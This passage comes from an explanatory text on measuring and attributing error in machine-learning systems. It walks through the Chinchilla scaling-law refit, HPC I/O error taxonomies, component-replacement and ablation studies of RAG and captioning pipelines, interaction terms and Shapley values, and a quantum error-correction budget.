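L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A/N^α is the loss from limited size, which is roughly the approximation error. B/D^β is the loss from limited data, which is mostly estimation error. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Because E comes from the fit, it includes any loss that does not shrink as N and D grow, though people often treat it as irreducible.

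*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered about 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. The table applies the 2022 and 2024 coefficients to Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their results and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Term | As published in 2022 | Refit in 2024 |
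|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Limited size, A/N^α | 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.083 | 482.01/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Limited data, B/D^β | 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.163 | 2,085.43/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by only 2%, but the loss from limited data is less than half as large in the refit. According to the published fit, limited data added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did, while according to the refit the two added about the same amount. A measured loss of 1.955 would be equally close to both totals, so it would not help to choose between the fits.

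This is possible because a low E with a slowly shrinking data term is hard to distinguish from a high E with a quickly shrinking one. With the 2022 coefficients before rounding, E and the data term add up to 2.40 at 5 billion tokens and 2.06 at 50 billion. With the refit, they add up to 2.41 and 2.07. The two totals start to differ noticeably only at 500 billion tokens, near the edge of the data, where they are 1.88 and 1.93. Chinchilla is well outside the range of the fitted models, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

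How the loss is divided affects decisions about training. Doubling the training data would reduce Chinchilla's loss by 0.029 according to the published fit, but by 0.017 according to the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the best use of computing power is about 70 training tokens per parameter under the 2022 fit and about 20 under theirs. Hoffmann and colleagues had also used two other methods, which agreed with the ratio of 20, and they built Chinchilla with that ratio. The agreement with those methods is independent support for the refit that the total loss could not have provided.

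Two mistakes caused the poor fit. The first was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in Chinchilla's data term from 0.142 to 0.163. The second caused an optimisation error in the scaling law itself. Averaging the fitting errors over the training runs, instead of adding them up, made the optimisation program stop too early, as one of the lead authors confirmed.

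The early stop also made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives 0.51 with a standard error of 0.02, and some of its coefficients remain very uncertain, such as B, which is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

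*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracts the points from the chart with a more precise method. It gives an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width reported in 2022. The narrow 2022 interval reappears if each repetition of the fit starts from the finished result instead of from scratch, which is consistent with the fitting program stopping before it has moved far from its starting point.

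*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts a separate search from each point on a grid of starting values and keeps the result that fits best. For a law with two terms like this one, the grid has 4,500 points. The search is thorough, but keeping only the best result hides any very different set of coefficients that fits almost as well.

### Predicting the speed of supercomputer jobs

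In *A Taxonomy of Error Sources in HPC I/O Machine Learning Models* (2022), Isakov, Currier and colleagues tried to measure every class of error in models that predict how fast a supercomputer job will read and write data. Such models tend to do worse in real use than in development. The researchers had records of about 100,000 jobs on Theta, at Argonne National Laboratory, and 1.1 million on Cori, at a computing centre run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They divided the error into five classes.

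| Class | Cause |
|---|---|
| Application modelling | The model does not capture how a program's own behaviour affects its speed |
| System modelling | The model does not capture changes that affect every job, such as a failing storage server |
| Generalisation | The job is unlike anything in the training data |
| Contention | Other jobs compete for the same disks and network |
| Noise | Random events, such as lost packets of data |

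For the first class, they looked for duplicates, which are jobs that run the same program and have identical recorded features. A model that receives only those features must predict the same speed for every job in a set of duplicates, and its best prediction is their average speed. The scatter around that average therefore estimates the lowest error any such model could achieve. Theta had 19,010 duplicates, and their median error was 10.01%. Cori had 504,920, with a median error of 14.15%.

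The researchers then tried to reach these limits. They tested 8,046 combinations of settings for XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, and reduced the median error on Theta to 10.51%. On Cori, the best of 300 neural networks reached 14.3%. Both kinds of model stopped improving just above the estimated limit, so changing the model's design was unlikely to help much more. Extra records about each program's behaviour did not help either, though Isakov (2022), in *Self-aware, Adaptive General-purpose Computing Systems*, cautions that this does not rule out a useful feature.

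To test for the second class, the researchers gave the model each job's start time. With enough examples, a model can use the time to memorise when the whole machine was running slowly, without any information about why. This reduced the median error from 16.49% to 10.02% on Cori, and reduced the error by 30.8% on Theta. Such a model is useless for forecasting because it has no data on future slowdowns, but it shows how much knowing the state of the machine could improve predictions. When the researchers replaced the start time with logs from Cori's storage system, the error was 9.96%, almost exactly the predicted improvement.

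To estimate generalisation error, the researchers trained a varied group of neural networks and looked for jobs on which the networks disagreed. Networks trained on many similar jobs should make similar predictions, even if the outcome is noisy, but their predictions for an unfamiliar job depend heavily on how each network is built. On Theta, 0.7% of jobs exceeded the threshold for disagreement, and those jobs accounted for 2.4% of the error. On Cori, the flagged jobs accounted for 2.1% of the error.

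The last test used duplicate jobs that started at the same moment. These share both the program's behaviour and the general state of the machine, so any difference in speed should come from contention or noise. On Theta, 68% of such jobs should fall within 5.71% of the predicted speed, and on Cori within 7.21%. The researchers had to correct for the small size of most groups, since 70% of those on Theta had just two jobs. If two identical jobs differ by 10%, each is only 5% from their average, which makes speeds look less variable than they are.

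The test gives one number for contention and noise together. The difference between them matters because better monitoring might eventually make some contention predictable, but nothing would make noise such as lost packets predictable.

### Why the tests have an order

Isakov explains that the researchers had to run the tests in order. A badly tuned model makes large errors unrelated to the machine, so they tuned it before adding the start time. They tested generalisation third, because disagreement between the networks indicates unfamiliar jobs only if the networks are already good at familiar ones. They removed the unfamiliar jobs before measuring contention and noise, since any that remained would have made the machine look noisier.

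This order is sensible, but it affects the shares. For example, the researchers assigned all of the error on a flagged job to generalisation, although noise presumably affected that job too.

The shares are percentages of the error of the original, untuned model. The figures come from pie charts and are assigned below to the classes that best fit the accompanying text and the stated totals. The assignment is least certain for Theta's system and noise entries, which might be swapped.

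| Class | Theta | Cori |
|---|---|---|
| Application modelling | 20.6% | 32.9% |
| System modelling | 16.0% | 9.4% |
| Generalisation | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Contention and noise | 26.9% | 42.2% |
| Unexplained | 32.9% | 13.5% |

Isakov and colleagues conclude that system noise is the dominant source of error, ahead of poor modelling and missing data. If the error is assigned correctly, contention and noise form the largest named class on both machines. But on Cori the two modelling classes add up to 42.3%, just as much as contention and noise, and on Theta the unexplained share is larger than the noise share.

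The conclusion is more convincing for a model that someone has already improved. If the builders could remove both classes of modelling error completely, contention and noise would make up about 73% of the remaining error on Cori but only 42% on Theta, where more than half would still be unexplained.

### Whether the five classes add up

The researchers define the error on each job as the sum of five terms, one for each class. This can hold for a single job, where one term might be +10% and another −4%. But they mostly report median absolute errors, which do not add. Suppose two independent, normally distributed errors have mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 4. Their median absolute errors are 2.0 and 2.7, which sum to 4.7, but the median absolute error of the two combined is 3.4.

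The unexplained shares show that the estimates are not guaranteed to agree. If the researchers had removed one class after another from the same set of jobs and called the remainder noise, the shares would always have added up to 100%. They measured contention and noise separately, so the sum could fall short of 100%, as it did here. They suggest that the duplicates may not be typical of all jobs, and that Cori's smaller gap may reflect its much larger collection of records. Duplicates make up 54% of the jobs on Cori but only 23.5% on Theta, which fits that explanation.

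The researchers' own figures for Cori suggest that something else may be missing. If 68% of simultaneous duplicates fall within 7.21% of the prediction, their median error must be below 7.21%, and for a normal distribution it would be about 4.9%. Yet the best model, with the storage logs, still had a median error of 9.96%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, sources other than contention and noise would have to contribute about 8.7%, more than contention and noise do together. Identical jobs that start together may be unusually steady, or the model may still have been missing something that better data could supply, in which case less of the error is unavoidable than the researchers thought. This comparison of medians does not have to match the 13.5%, because the pie charts show average errors, to which a few very erratic jobs can contribute a lot.

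The size of the system entry is also uncertain. The Cori model had a median error of 16.49% before the researchers added the start time, but tuned models had reached 14.3% in the earlier test. If the difference is leftover application error, some of the improvement credited to the start time should be counted as application error instead. The difference may also come from a different selection of jobs.

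There are also physical reasons to doubt that the components of the error simply add up. Isakov and colleagues note that noisy records can interfere with training, so a machine with less noise might also produce a better model of the applications. They also describe the effects of the whole machine and of neighbouring jobs as overlapping.

The individual tests proved more reliable than the sum. The duplicates gave a limit that tuned models approached but did not beat, and the start time predicted the result of using the storage logs. Both tests predicted the result of a specific repair, which the researchers then made to check the prediction.

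Even so, the budget does little to explain why these models do badly in real use, because the test jobs came from the same period as the training jobs and few were unlike them. When the researchers trained a model on jobs from January 2018 to July 2019, its median error was low on other jobs from those months and rose sharply on later ones. An operator trying to explain that rise would get little help from the budget, in which generalisation accounts for only 2% to 4% of the error.

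## Replacing components in a chain of models

A chain of models is easier to analyze part by part than a single trained model, because people can often read and correct the output each model passes to the next. *Component replacement* means replacing one component's output with a correct one and counting how many of the system's failures disappear.

### Swapping in correct outputs

The builders of the question-answering system reuse the 1,000 test questions on which it failed 300 times. For each question, someone who knows the collection picks out the documents that contain the answer. The builders give these to the writer in place of the retriever's results. Then they rerun everything downstream of the replacement, which here is only the writer, and mark the new answers with the same key. If 220 failures remain, the perfect retriever has removed 80, so by this procedure the retriever's contribution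 is 80 failures.

Replacing the writer takes more care because it is the last component, so its correct output is the correct answer. Substituting the answer key would remove all 300 failures, regardless of how many the writer caused. The replacement has to be correct given what the writer received, so the builders have an expert write the best answer possible from the retriever's original documents. If 200 failures remain, the writer's contribution is 100. That number depends partly on the rules for the expert. An expert allowed to use general knowledge, as the writer does, will leave fewer failures than one limited to the documents.

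Using the same questions in both runs makes the comparison more precise. If the perfect retriever repairs 80 answers and spoils none, that gain of 80 has a standard uncertainty of about 9. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each run, the uncertainty would be about 20. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so some failures will vanish and others appear even when no component is replaced. The builders should therefore rerun the unchanged system as a control.

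The figure of 80 for the retriever is a third lower than the builders' estimate from injecting irrelevant documents, probably because some of the questions on which the retriever actually fails are hard to answer even with the right document.

Together the two contributions account for 180 of the 300 failures, leaving a residual of 120 seemingly unexplained failures. The builders need to replace both components at once before they blame these on ambiguous questions or a bad answer key.

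### Removing a component or testing it alone

Researchers more often do the opposite experiment, called *ablation*, in which they remove a component or substitute a cruder one. Suppose the question-answering system fails on 700 questions without its retriever. The retriever then prevents 400 failures, and a perfect one would prevent another 80. Preventing 400 failures is a good reason to keep the retriever, but that figure is little help in judging whether improving it is worthwhile.

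*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a question-answering system for a scientific facility that uses a reranker to sort retrieved documents by relevance. Replacing the reranker with an older method reduced the system's recall of vital information by 32.8 percentage points (95% interval 19.1 to 47.4). In a separate test on 10,000 documents, two other modern rerankers scored 83.3 and 84.7 on a measure of ranking quality, close to the original's 86.9. A bad reranker can severely reduce this system's recall, but neither comparison shows how much a perfect one would improve it.

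The same ablations show why the choice of total error matters. Removing the component that interprets dates and times reduced recall by 6.7 points but also slightly reduced the rate of invented claims, from 7.7% to 6.9%.

Testing a component by itself can also mislead. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieving more passages raised the chance of including the right one. But answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell, perhaps because the model writing the answers received more irrelevant text. Someone who tested only the retriever would have chosen to retrieve too many passages.

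That paper also sorts failures by inspection. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval failure if no retrieved passage came from the right source, and as a generation failure if the retrieved passages contained the evidence. Inspection takes much less work than an experiment, but an answer counted as a retrieval failure might still be wrong if the system were given the right passage.

Small language models usually fail to answer questions they don't already know, even when given the correct passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested this in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions classed as unknown to it, or about 21% with more lenient marking. In 61% of this model's failures, its answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and in another 24% it declined to answer.

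### People as replacement parts

Some of the earliest replacement studies used people to do a component's job. In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors*, Parikh and Zitnick (2011) studied a program that finds people in photographs. The program extracts features such as edges, uses them to detect body parts, checks whether the parts are in a plausible arrangement, and removes duplicate detections. Online workers did the work of different sections of this pipeline. To replace the part detector, for example, they labelled small patches of the photographs, shown in random order, as a head, a torso, another body part or background. Ten workers labelled each patch.

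Parikh and Zitnick scored each combination of humans and software by *average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. On 100 difficult photographs, the automatic program scored 0.46. Having humans detect the parts raised average precision by up to 0.24, while having them judge how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference. The researchers concluded that part detection was the weakest component.

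Letting people use the whole image and remove duplicates added as much as 0.15. But people also did the earlier steps in that comparison, so the automatic program might gain a different amount from the same change.

People are also an imperfect standard of correctness. Parikh and Zitnick explain in *Human-Debugging of Machines* that a worker must receive only the information the component receives, because someone who sees the whole photograph will use knowledge that the component lacks. The researchers therefore had to turn the program's internal data into abstract pictures. In a related experiment, people scored 34% when the data appeared as coloured bars and 50% when the same data appeared as a heat map. The workers who judged the arrangement of body parts also saw an abstract picture, with a different colour for each part, which may partly explain why they did not improve on the software.

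### Repairing an image-captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used human corrections to find out which improvements would most help a photo-captioning system. The system has three components. A visual detector lists words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the image. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without seeing the image. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks the best one.

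The researchers ran the system on 1,000 images and paid online workers to correct the output of each component. For the visual detector, the workers added missing objects and activities to its list and removed wrong ones. For the language model, they marked captions that were not fluent or made no sense, without seeing the image, and the researchers deleted those captions. For the reranker, the workers chose the best of its top ten captions. The researchers passed each correction to the unchanged downstream components, and workers rated the final captions from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or a 5.

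| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Net failures removed | Cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 102 | $450 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 15 | $900 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 158 | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | 291 | $1,600 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the visual detector would help more than improving the reranker. Testing the reranker cost $250 and rating the captions cost another $250, much less than months of work on the wrong component would have cost.

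The corrections were not equally thorough, however. Workers could delete the language model's bad captions but could not write better ones, so the 15 failures attributed to it are only those that filtering its captions fixed. A language model that wrote captions as well as a person might have prevented many more failures. The reranker's correction could help only if one of the ten captions was good, and for 19.2% of the images most workers found none that fitted.

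Even with all three corrections, 131 of the original 422 failures remained. Some of these came from the system's design. One photograph showed a guitar, but "guitar" was not in the detector's vocabulary, so the caption could not mention it. In another case, "horse" was on the corrected list, but the language model assigned the scene such a low probability that it did not produce a caption describing it.

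### Better components and worse captions

Some corrections to the visual detector did not improve the captions. Correcting the objects alone raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 69.1%, while correcting the activities alone lowered it from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone. Differences of about 1 point on 1,000 images could easily be chance, but individual captions show how a correction can do harm. The language model combined the corrected activities with the objects poorly, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office".

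In another example, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing the computer from the list made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead.

If correcting one component's output repairs 95 final answers and spoils 15, the number of correct answers rises by 80, just as it would if the correction repaired 80 and spoiled none. The builders should therefore compare the answers question by question. The 15 spoiled answers are evidence that the next component relies on the old mistakes or cannot handle the corrected input.

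### A constant propagation factor

Replacement experiments would be less necessary if every component passed on a fixed share of its error. Chowdhury, Magdon-Ismail and Yener (2019), in *Quantifying contribution and propagation of error from computational steps*, propose a model with this property for image classification. Their pipelines extract features from an image, transform them, and then classify the image, with a choice of algorithms at each step.

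The researchers define a step's contribution as the extra error from choosing its algorithm at random while optimising everything else. This definition doesn't use a correct output for the step, so the contribution depends on which algorithms are available. If a step has two algorithms with best achievable errors of 0.30 and 0.50, its contribution is their average minus the best, or 0.10. Adding a third algorithm with an error of 0.90 raises the contribution to 0.27, although the best pipeline is unchanged.

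To separate a step's own error from the error it passes on, Chowdhury and colleagues use two equations:

ΔE₁ = α + γα

ΔE₂ = α + γ(α + ΔE₃)

Here α is the direct error and γ is the propagation factor, so γα is the propagated error. ΔE₁ is the step's contribution when the later steps are at their best. ΔE₂ is its contribution when simple benchmark algorithms do the later steps. ΔE₃ is the extra error from using those benchmarks in the later steps when the step itself also uses a benchmark. If ΔE₁, ΔE₂ and ΔE₃ are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.10, then γ = (0.14 − 0.12)/0.10 = 0.2, the direct error is 0.10 and the propagated error is 0.02.

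On four sets of medical and materials-science images, direct error made up most of the total, and feature extraction contributed more than the other steps. This split depends heavily on the assumption that γ is constant along the pipeline. Two equations with two unknowns almost always have a solution, and the direct and propagated errors add up to ΔE₁ by construction. The researchers also estimate a smaller propagation factor for later steps, which fits the intuition that early errors pass through more steps but is hard to reconcile with a constant factor.

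The captioning system is harder to describe with such a model because correcting its detector improved some captions and made others worse. A single factor could at best describe the average effect.

### Upgrades that defeat themselves

Nushi and colleagues did not retrain the language model after correcting the detector. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that retraining does not always teach a later model to use better input. They call an upgrade a *self-defeating improvement* if it makes one model better at its own task but makes a later model worse, even after engineers retrain the later model.

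To see how this can happen, suppose a depth model estimates how far away everything in a scene is, and a car detector uses its estimates. Consider four expected errors:

- R₀ is the error of the best possible detector, with no restrictions.
- R₁ is the error of the best possible detector that has to use this depth model.
- R₂ is the error of the best detector of the chosen kind that uses this depth model.
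- R₃ is the error of the detector that the engineers actually trained.

Then

R₃ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂)

The terms on the right are the *upstream error*, the *downstream approximation error* and the *downstream estimation error*. As with a single model, they add up by construction. If an upgrade to the depth model makes the detector worse, at least one of the terms must have grown.

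The upstream error grows when the upgrade improves something the later model does not need but worsens something it does need. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which is useless to a later model that identifies breeds. The approximation error grows when the later model is too simple to use the new input, and the estimation error grows when the later model would need more training data to learn from it.

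When two upstream models feed a third, Wu and colleagues split the upstream error further and add a *compatibility error*, which arises because one upstream model is not the best match for the other. Suppose a question-answering system has two search programs. One finds the right document for 60% of questions and the other for 70%, but they succeed on partly different questions, so together they cover 90%. If the builders replace the weaker program with a copy of the stronger one, the success rate of that component rises from 60% to 70%, but the pair's coverage falls from 90% to 70%.

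### Measuring depth for cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from a pair of cameras. The depth model measures *disparity*, the shift in an object's position between the left and right images, which is larger for nearer objects. The original model was trained to minimise depth error, while the upgraded model was trained to minimise disparity error, which the researchers also used to measure its quality. They retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, to work with the upgraded model. The detection scores below are 3D average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

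| | Original depth model | Upgraded depth model | Perfect depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The scores for cars fell by only about 1 point, but they fell for both detectors, and also when the researchers scored the detections on a map seen from above. The likely cause is a larger upstream error at long range, where most of the cars were. The upgrade reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to about 1.2 within 20 metres, but raised it from about 1.1 to about 1.2 beyond 20 metres.

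This does not explain the result for pedestrians, because the researchers scored pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. They suspected that noisy data on distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To test this, they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only. The new depth model then raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20 for Point-RCNN and from 44.10 to 46.14 for Frustum PointNet, which is good evidence that the problem lay in the detectors' training. Even so, the retrained Point-RCNN system with the new depth model was no better than the original, which had scored 34.42.

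The column for perfect depth shows that the result of a replacement experiment can be a poor forecast of what a real upgrade will do. Perfect depth would raise Point-RCNN's score for cars by 28 points, so an error budget based on replacement would, probably correctly, count the depth model as a major source of error. Yet the upgrade the researchers made lowered the score by about 1 point.

### Correct information for a retail assistant

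*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement study of RetailRAG, a modern language-model system that answers questions about a simulated retail business. The business's records are partly in database tables and partly in free text, such as reviews and sales scripts. One question asks for the average review rating of the seller who presented a particular brand of canned vegetables. To answer it, the system has to identify the seller in one source and then look up the ratings in another.

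RetailRAG answered 42.9% of 1,680 questions correctly with the openly available model gpt-oss-120b. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with human grades on a sample. The researchers then supplied correct information to one stage at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for questions that link two or three simpler ones, grouped by whether the evidence was in tables, in text or in both.

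| Correct information supplied | Two linked: tables | Two linked: text | Two linked: both | Three linked: tables | Three linked: text | Three linked: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 40.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 | 22.1 | 25.5 |
| Which sources to search | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 39.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Plan of steps | 69.0 | 32.9 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 25.0 | 44.4 |
| Intermediate answers | 46.9 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 50.2 | 43.3 | 46.9 |
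| Evidence for every step | 97.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 98.7 |

Given the correct evidence, the system was right at least 97% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is retrieving the evidence and that writing the answer is not a bottleneck. This result differs greatly from that of the small models that ignored a correct passage, so how much a perfect retriever helps depends on the model that reads its results.

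However, supplying the evidence for every step replaces several stages at once, because the system no longer has to choose sources, plan the steps or carry results from one step to the next. The last row therefore attributes almost all the failures to the stages before the final answer, without dividing them among those stages.

A test with clean evidence also can't show how the final stage handles bad evidence. In a separate check of answers from ten language models running in RetailRAG, 32.4% of all answers were wrong and made claims that the retrieved evidence did not support. A more careful model might have said that the evidence was missing. That answer would still have counted as wrong, but it may do a business much less damage than an invented figure.

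Supplying correct information sometimes made the results worse. With the correct plan, accuracy on two-part text questions fell from 40.0% to 32.9%. With the correct intermediate answers, accuracy on two-part table questions fell from 56.1% to 46.9%. If the three groups of two-part questions are about equal in size, each has roughly 240 questions. If the runs are also treated as independent, the drops are about 1.6 and 2 standard errors, so they could be partly due to chance. But the later stages may also work best with the kind of input they normally get from the earlier stages. For example, the system's own plans might include extra searches that sometimes make up for a failed step, and the correct plan might leave them out.

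Choi and colleagues also removed parts of RetailRAG. The largest average losses came from removing a briefing on the database's structure and a routine that repairs failed steps. These parts prevent many failures, but they are not necessarily the source of the failures that remain.

### Choosing a realistic replacement

The right document for a question is fairly easy to identify, but free text often has no single correct version. Suppose one model summarises customers' complaints and another drafts replies from the summaries. Two experts would write different summaries, and the replies might then fail in different cases. If one expert's summaries remove 30 failures and the other's remove 50, that difference is part of the uncertainty in the summariser's contribution. The experts should not see the ideal reply before writing, because they might include hints from it in their summaries, which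 would exaggerate the summariser's contribution.

A correct replacement can also be unrealistically clean. If the builders of the question-answering system give the writer only the document that contains the answer, they remove the distracting documents as well as supplying the missing one. A more realistic replacement keeps the retriever's list and swaps the lowest-ranked document for the right one. This is closer to what a better retriever would deliver and to the input the writer usually receives. Retraining the writer on perfect documents would also deal with the unfamiliar input, but the experiment would then change both components.

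Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by using only some of the human corrections, and the result depends on which ones are used. The builders' retriever misses the right document on 200 questions, and correcting all 200 removes 80 failures. A new retriever that finds 60 of the missing documents would probably remove fewer than the proportional 24 failures, because it is likely to find the documents for the more ordinary questions, many of which the writer already answers from its training. The builders can check by supplying only those 60 documents and rerunning the writer. If 10 failures disappear, the upgrade delivers an eighth of the improvement from a perfect retriever.

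## Interactions between causes

Replacing one component at a time explained 180 of the question-answering system's 300 failures. A perfect retriever removed 80 and a perfect writer removed 100, which left a residual of 120. To investigate the residual, the builders repair both components at once by having the expert write every answer from the correct documents, which leaves only 20 failures.

Together, the two repairs remove 280 failures, 100 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 100 is an *interaction*, the difference between the joint effect of two or more sources and the sum of their separate effects.

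The builders can trace the residual by comparing the runs question by question. Only the retriever had gone wrong on 80 questions, and only the writer on 100. Both had gone wrong on another 100, so repairing either one alone still left a wrong answer. Neither was at fault in the last 20 failures, which probably come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key. Interaction between two components already on the list therefore accounted for 100 of the 120 failures in the residual. Without the joint run, the builders might have searched for a missing source to explain all 120.

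The totals alone would not have settled this. Suppose either repair alone would have fixed 30 of the failures, and another 130 needed both. The four runs would still have given 300, 220, 200 and 20 failures. The interaction of 100 is the number of failures that need both repairs minus the number that either repair alone would fix.

### Three budgets from the same runs

| Method | Retriever | Writer | Sum | Share of the 300 failures |
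|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one component at a time | 80 | 100 | 180 | 60% |
| Count every failure in which the component went wrong | 180 | 200 | 380 | 127% |
| Shapley values | 130 | 150 | 280 | 93% |

Counting every fault gives more than 100% because it counts the 100 shared failures twice. A *Shapley value* is a source's effect averaged over every order in which the sources could be removed. Repairing the retriever first removes 80 failures. Repairing it after the writer removes 180, because the total falls from 200 to 20, so the retriever's average is 130. Repairing the writer removes 100 failures if it is repaired first and 200 if it is repaired second, so its average is 150.

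The retriever's share of the failures is 27%, 60% or 43% depending on the budget, though none of these budgets contains an arithmetic mistake. The Shapley values leave a residual of 20, which is the correct number of failures from other causes. But the builders could have found that number from the joint run alone, by subtracting 280 from 300.

Faults can interact without being correlated. If the two components' faults were independent, they would still coincide on about 36 of the 1,000 questions (18% of 20%), and those failures would need both repairs. The actual overlap of 100 is larger, probably because obscure questions are hard for both components.

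### When either repair is enough

Suppose that on 100 questions the retriever delivers both an outdated document and the current one, and the writer uses the outdated one. A retriever that left out the old document would prevent all 100 failures, and so would a writer that checked the dates. The separate contributions therefore add up to 200 failures, or 200% of the total. Making both repairs prevents only 100 failures, so the interaction is 100 − 200 = −100.

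The 200% total is useful because it shows that either repair alone would fix all the failures, so the builders can choose the easier one. The Shapley values are 50% for each component, which correctly sum to 100% but could lead a reader to expect that a single repair would leave half the failures.

### The general form

Let v(S) be the number of failures that disappear when the builders repair a set of components S. They can write it as a sum of terms, one for each component or group of components in S:

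v(S) = Σ I(T), summed over every non-empty group T within S

For a single component, I is its separate effect, or *main effect*. For a pair,

I(i, j) = v(i, j) − v(i) − v(j)

A three-way term is the joint effect of three repairs minus their three main effects and three pairwise terms. The term for a larger group is its joint effect minus the main effects and all interaction terms for smaller groups within it.

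Measuring every term for n components takes 2ⁿ runs, including the run with no repairs, so ten components need 1,024. If the builders assume that only main effects and pairwise interactions matter, ten components need 56 runs. The assumption fails for any question on which three components all went wrong, because repairing one or two of them changes nothing.

Interactions are also easy to miss. The interaction of 100 has a standard uncertainty of about 10 if the builders use the same questions for all four runs, but about 24 if they use a separate sample of 1,000 questions for each run. With the larger uncertainty, an interaction of 30 would look like chance. Failing to detect an interaction is therefore weak evidence that the effects add.

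The same overlap can give an interaction of the opposite sign depending on whether the experiment repairs a faulty system or damages a working one. Starting from the fully repaired system, with its 20 failures, putting back the retriever's faults adds 180 failures, putting back the writer's adds 200, and putting back both adds 280. The interaction is therefore 280 − (180 + 200) = −100, compared with +100 when the experiment starts from the faulty system and repairs it.

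The Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of components in S. The factor in front is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. Dividing each interaction equally among the components involved is simpler and gives the same values, so the retriever gets its own 80 failures plus half of the 100 shared ones.

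### A quantum budget with cross terms

Google's researchers could use a linear error budget for their quantum processors because they chose a total that roughly equals the sum of the contributions. *Realization of real-time fault-tolerant quantum error correction* (Ryan-Anderson, Bohnet and colleagues, 2021) gives a budget for the logical error rate itself, on a ten-qubit Honeywell computer that stores information in trapped ions (charged atoms). Seven qubits held one logical qubit, and the other three checked it for errors.

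The code can correct any single error, so ideally the logical qubit fails only when at least two errors occur. If two sources each produce errors at a rate p, failures are proportional to (p + p)², or 4p². Removing either source leaves p², a 75% reduction, so the two sources' contributions add up to 150%.

The researchers therefore included second-order terms:

logical error rate = Σ aᵢpᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

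Researchers simulated a quantum computer with only one type of error switched on, varied its strength, and fitted a curve to get its linear and squared terms. They then switched on two types at a time to get the cross terms. Gate errors accounted for 49% of the logical error rate, dephasing for 45%, and errors in preparing and measuring qubits for 6%. Dephasing is unwanted drift in a qubit's phase, much of which happens while the qubit waits or moves. It causes an error in about 0.02% of operations, compared with 0.31% for a two-qubit gate, so a list of physical error rates would have badly understated its importance.

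To calculate these percentages, Ryan-Anderson and colleagues gave each source its own terms plus its row of cross terms. If the table of cross terms is symmetric, this splits every pairwise interaction equally between the two sources, as Shapley values do. A different rule would have given different percentages from the same simulations.

The percentages are also a poor guide to the improvements the computer needed. The researchers wanted the logical error rate to fall below the error rate of a two-qubit gate. Although dephasing had a 45% share, simulations suggested that reducing it would probably not be enough. They also had to reduce leakage, which was not a leading source of error, and cut gate errors to about a third of their existing level.

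The researchers adjusted the dephasing rate until the simulated logical error rate (2.76% per cycle) matched the measured rate (2.70%), so the agreement is not independent evidence that the simulation is accurate. Logical states that phase errors do not disturb provide a better test. For these, the simulation gave an error rate of 0.72% and the experiment gave 1.09%, a gap about 12 times the combined statistical uncertainty. The simulation overestimated the error for some of the other states, which hid the gap in the total.

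### The argument against a unique share

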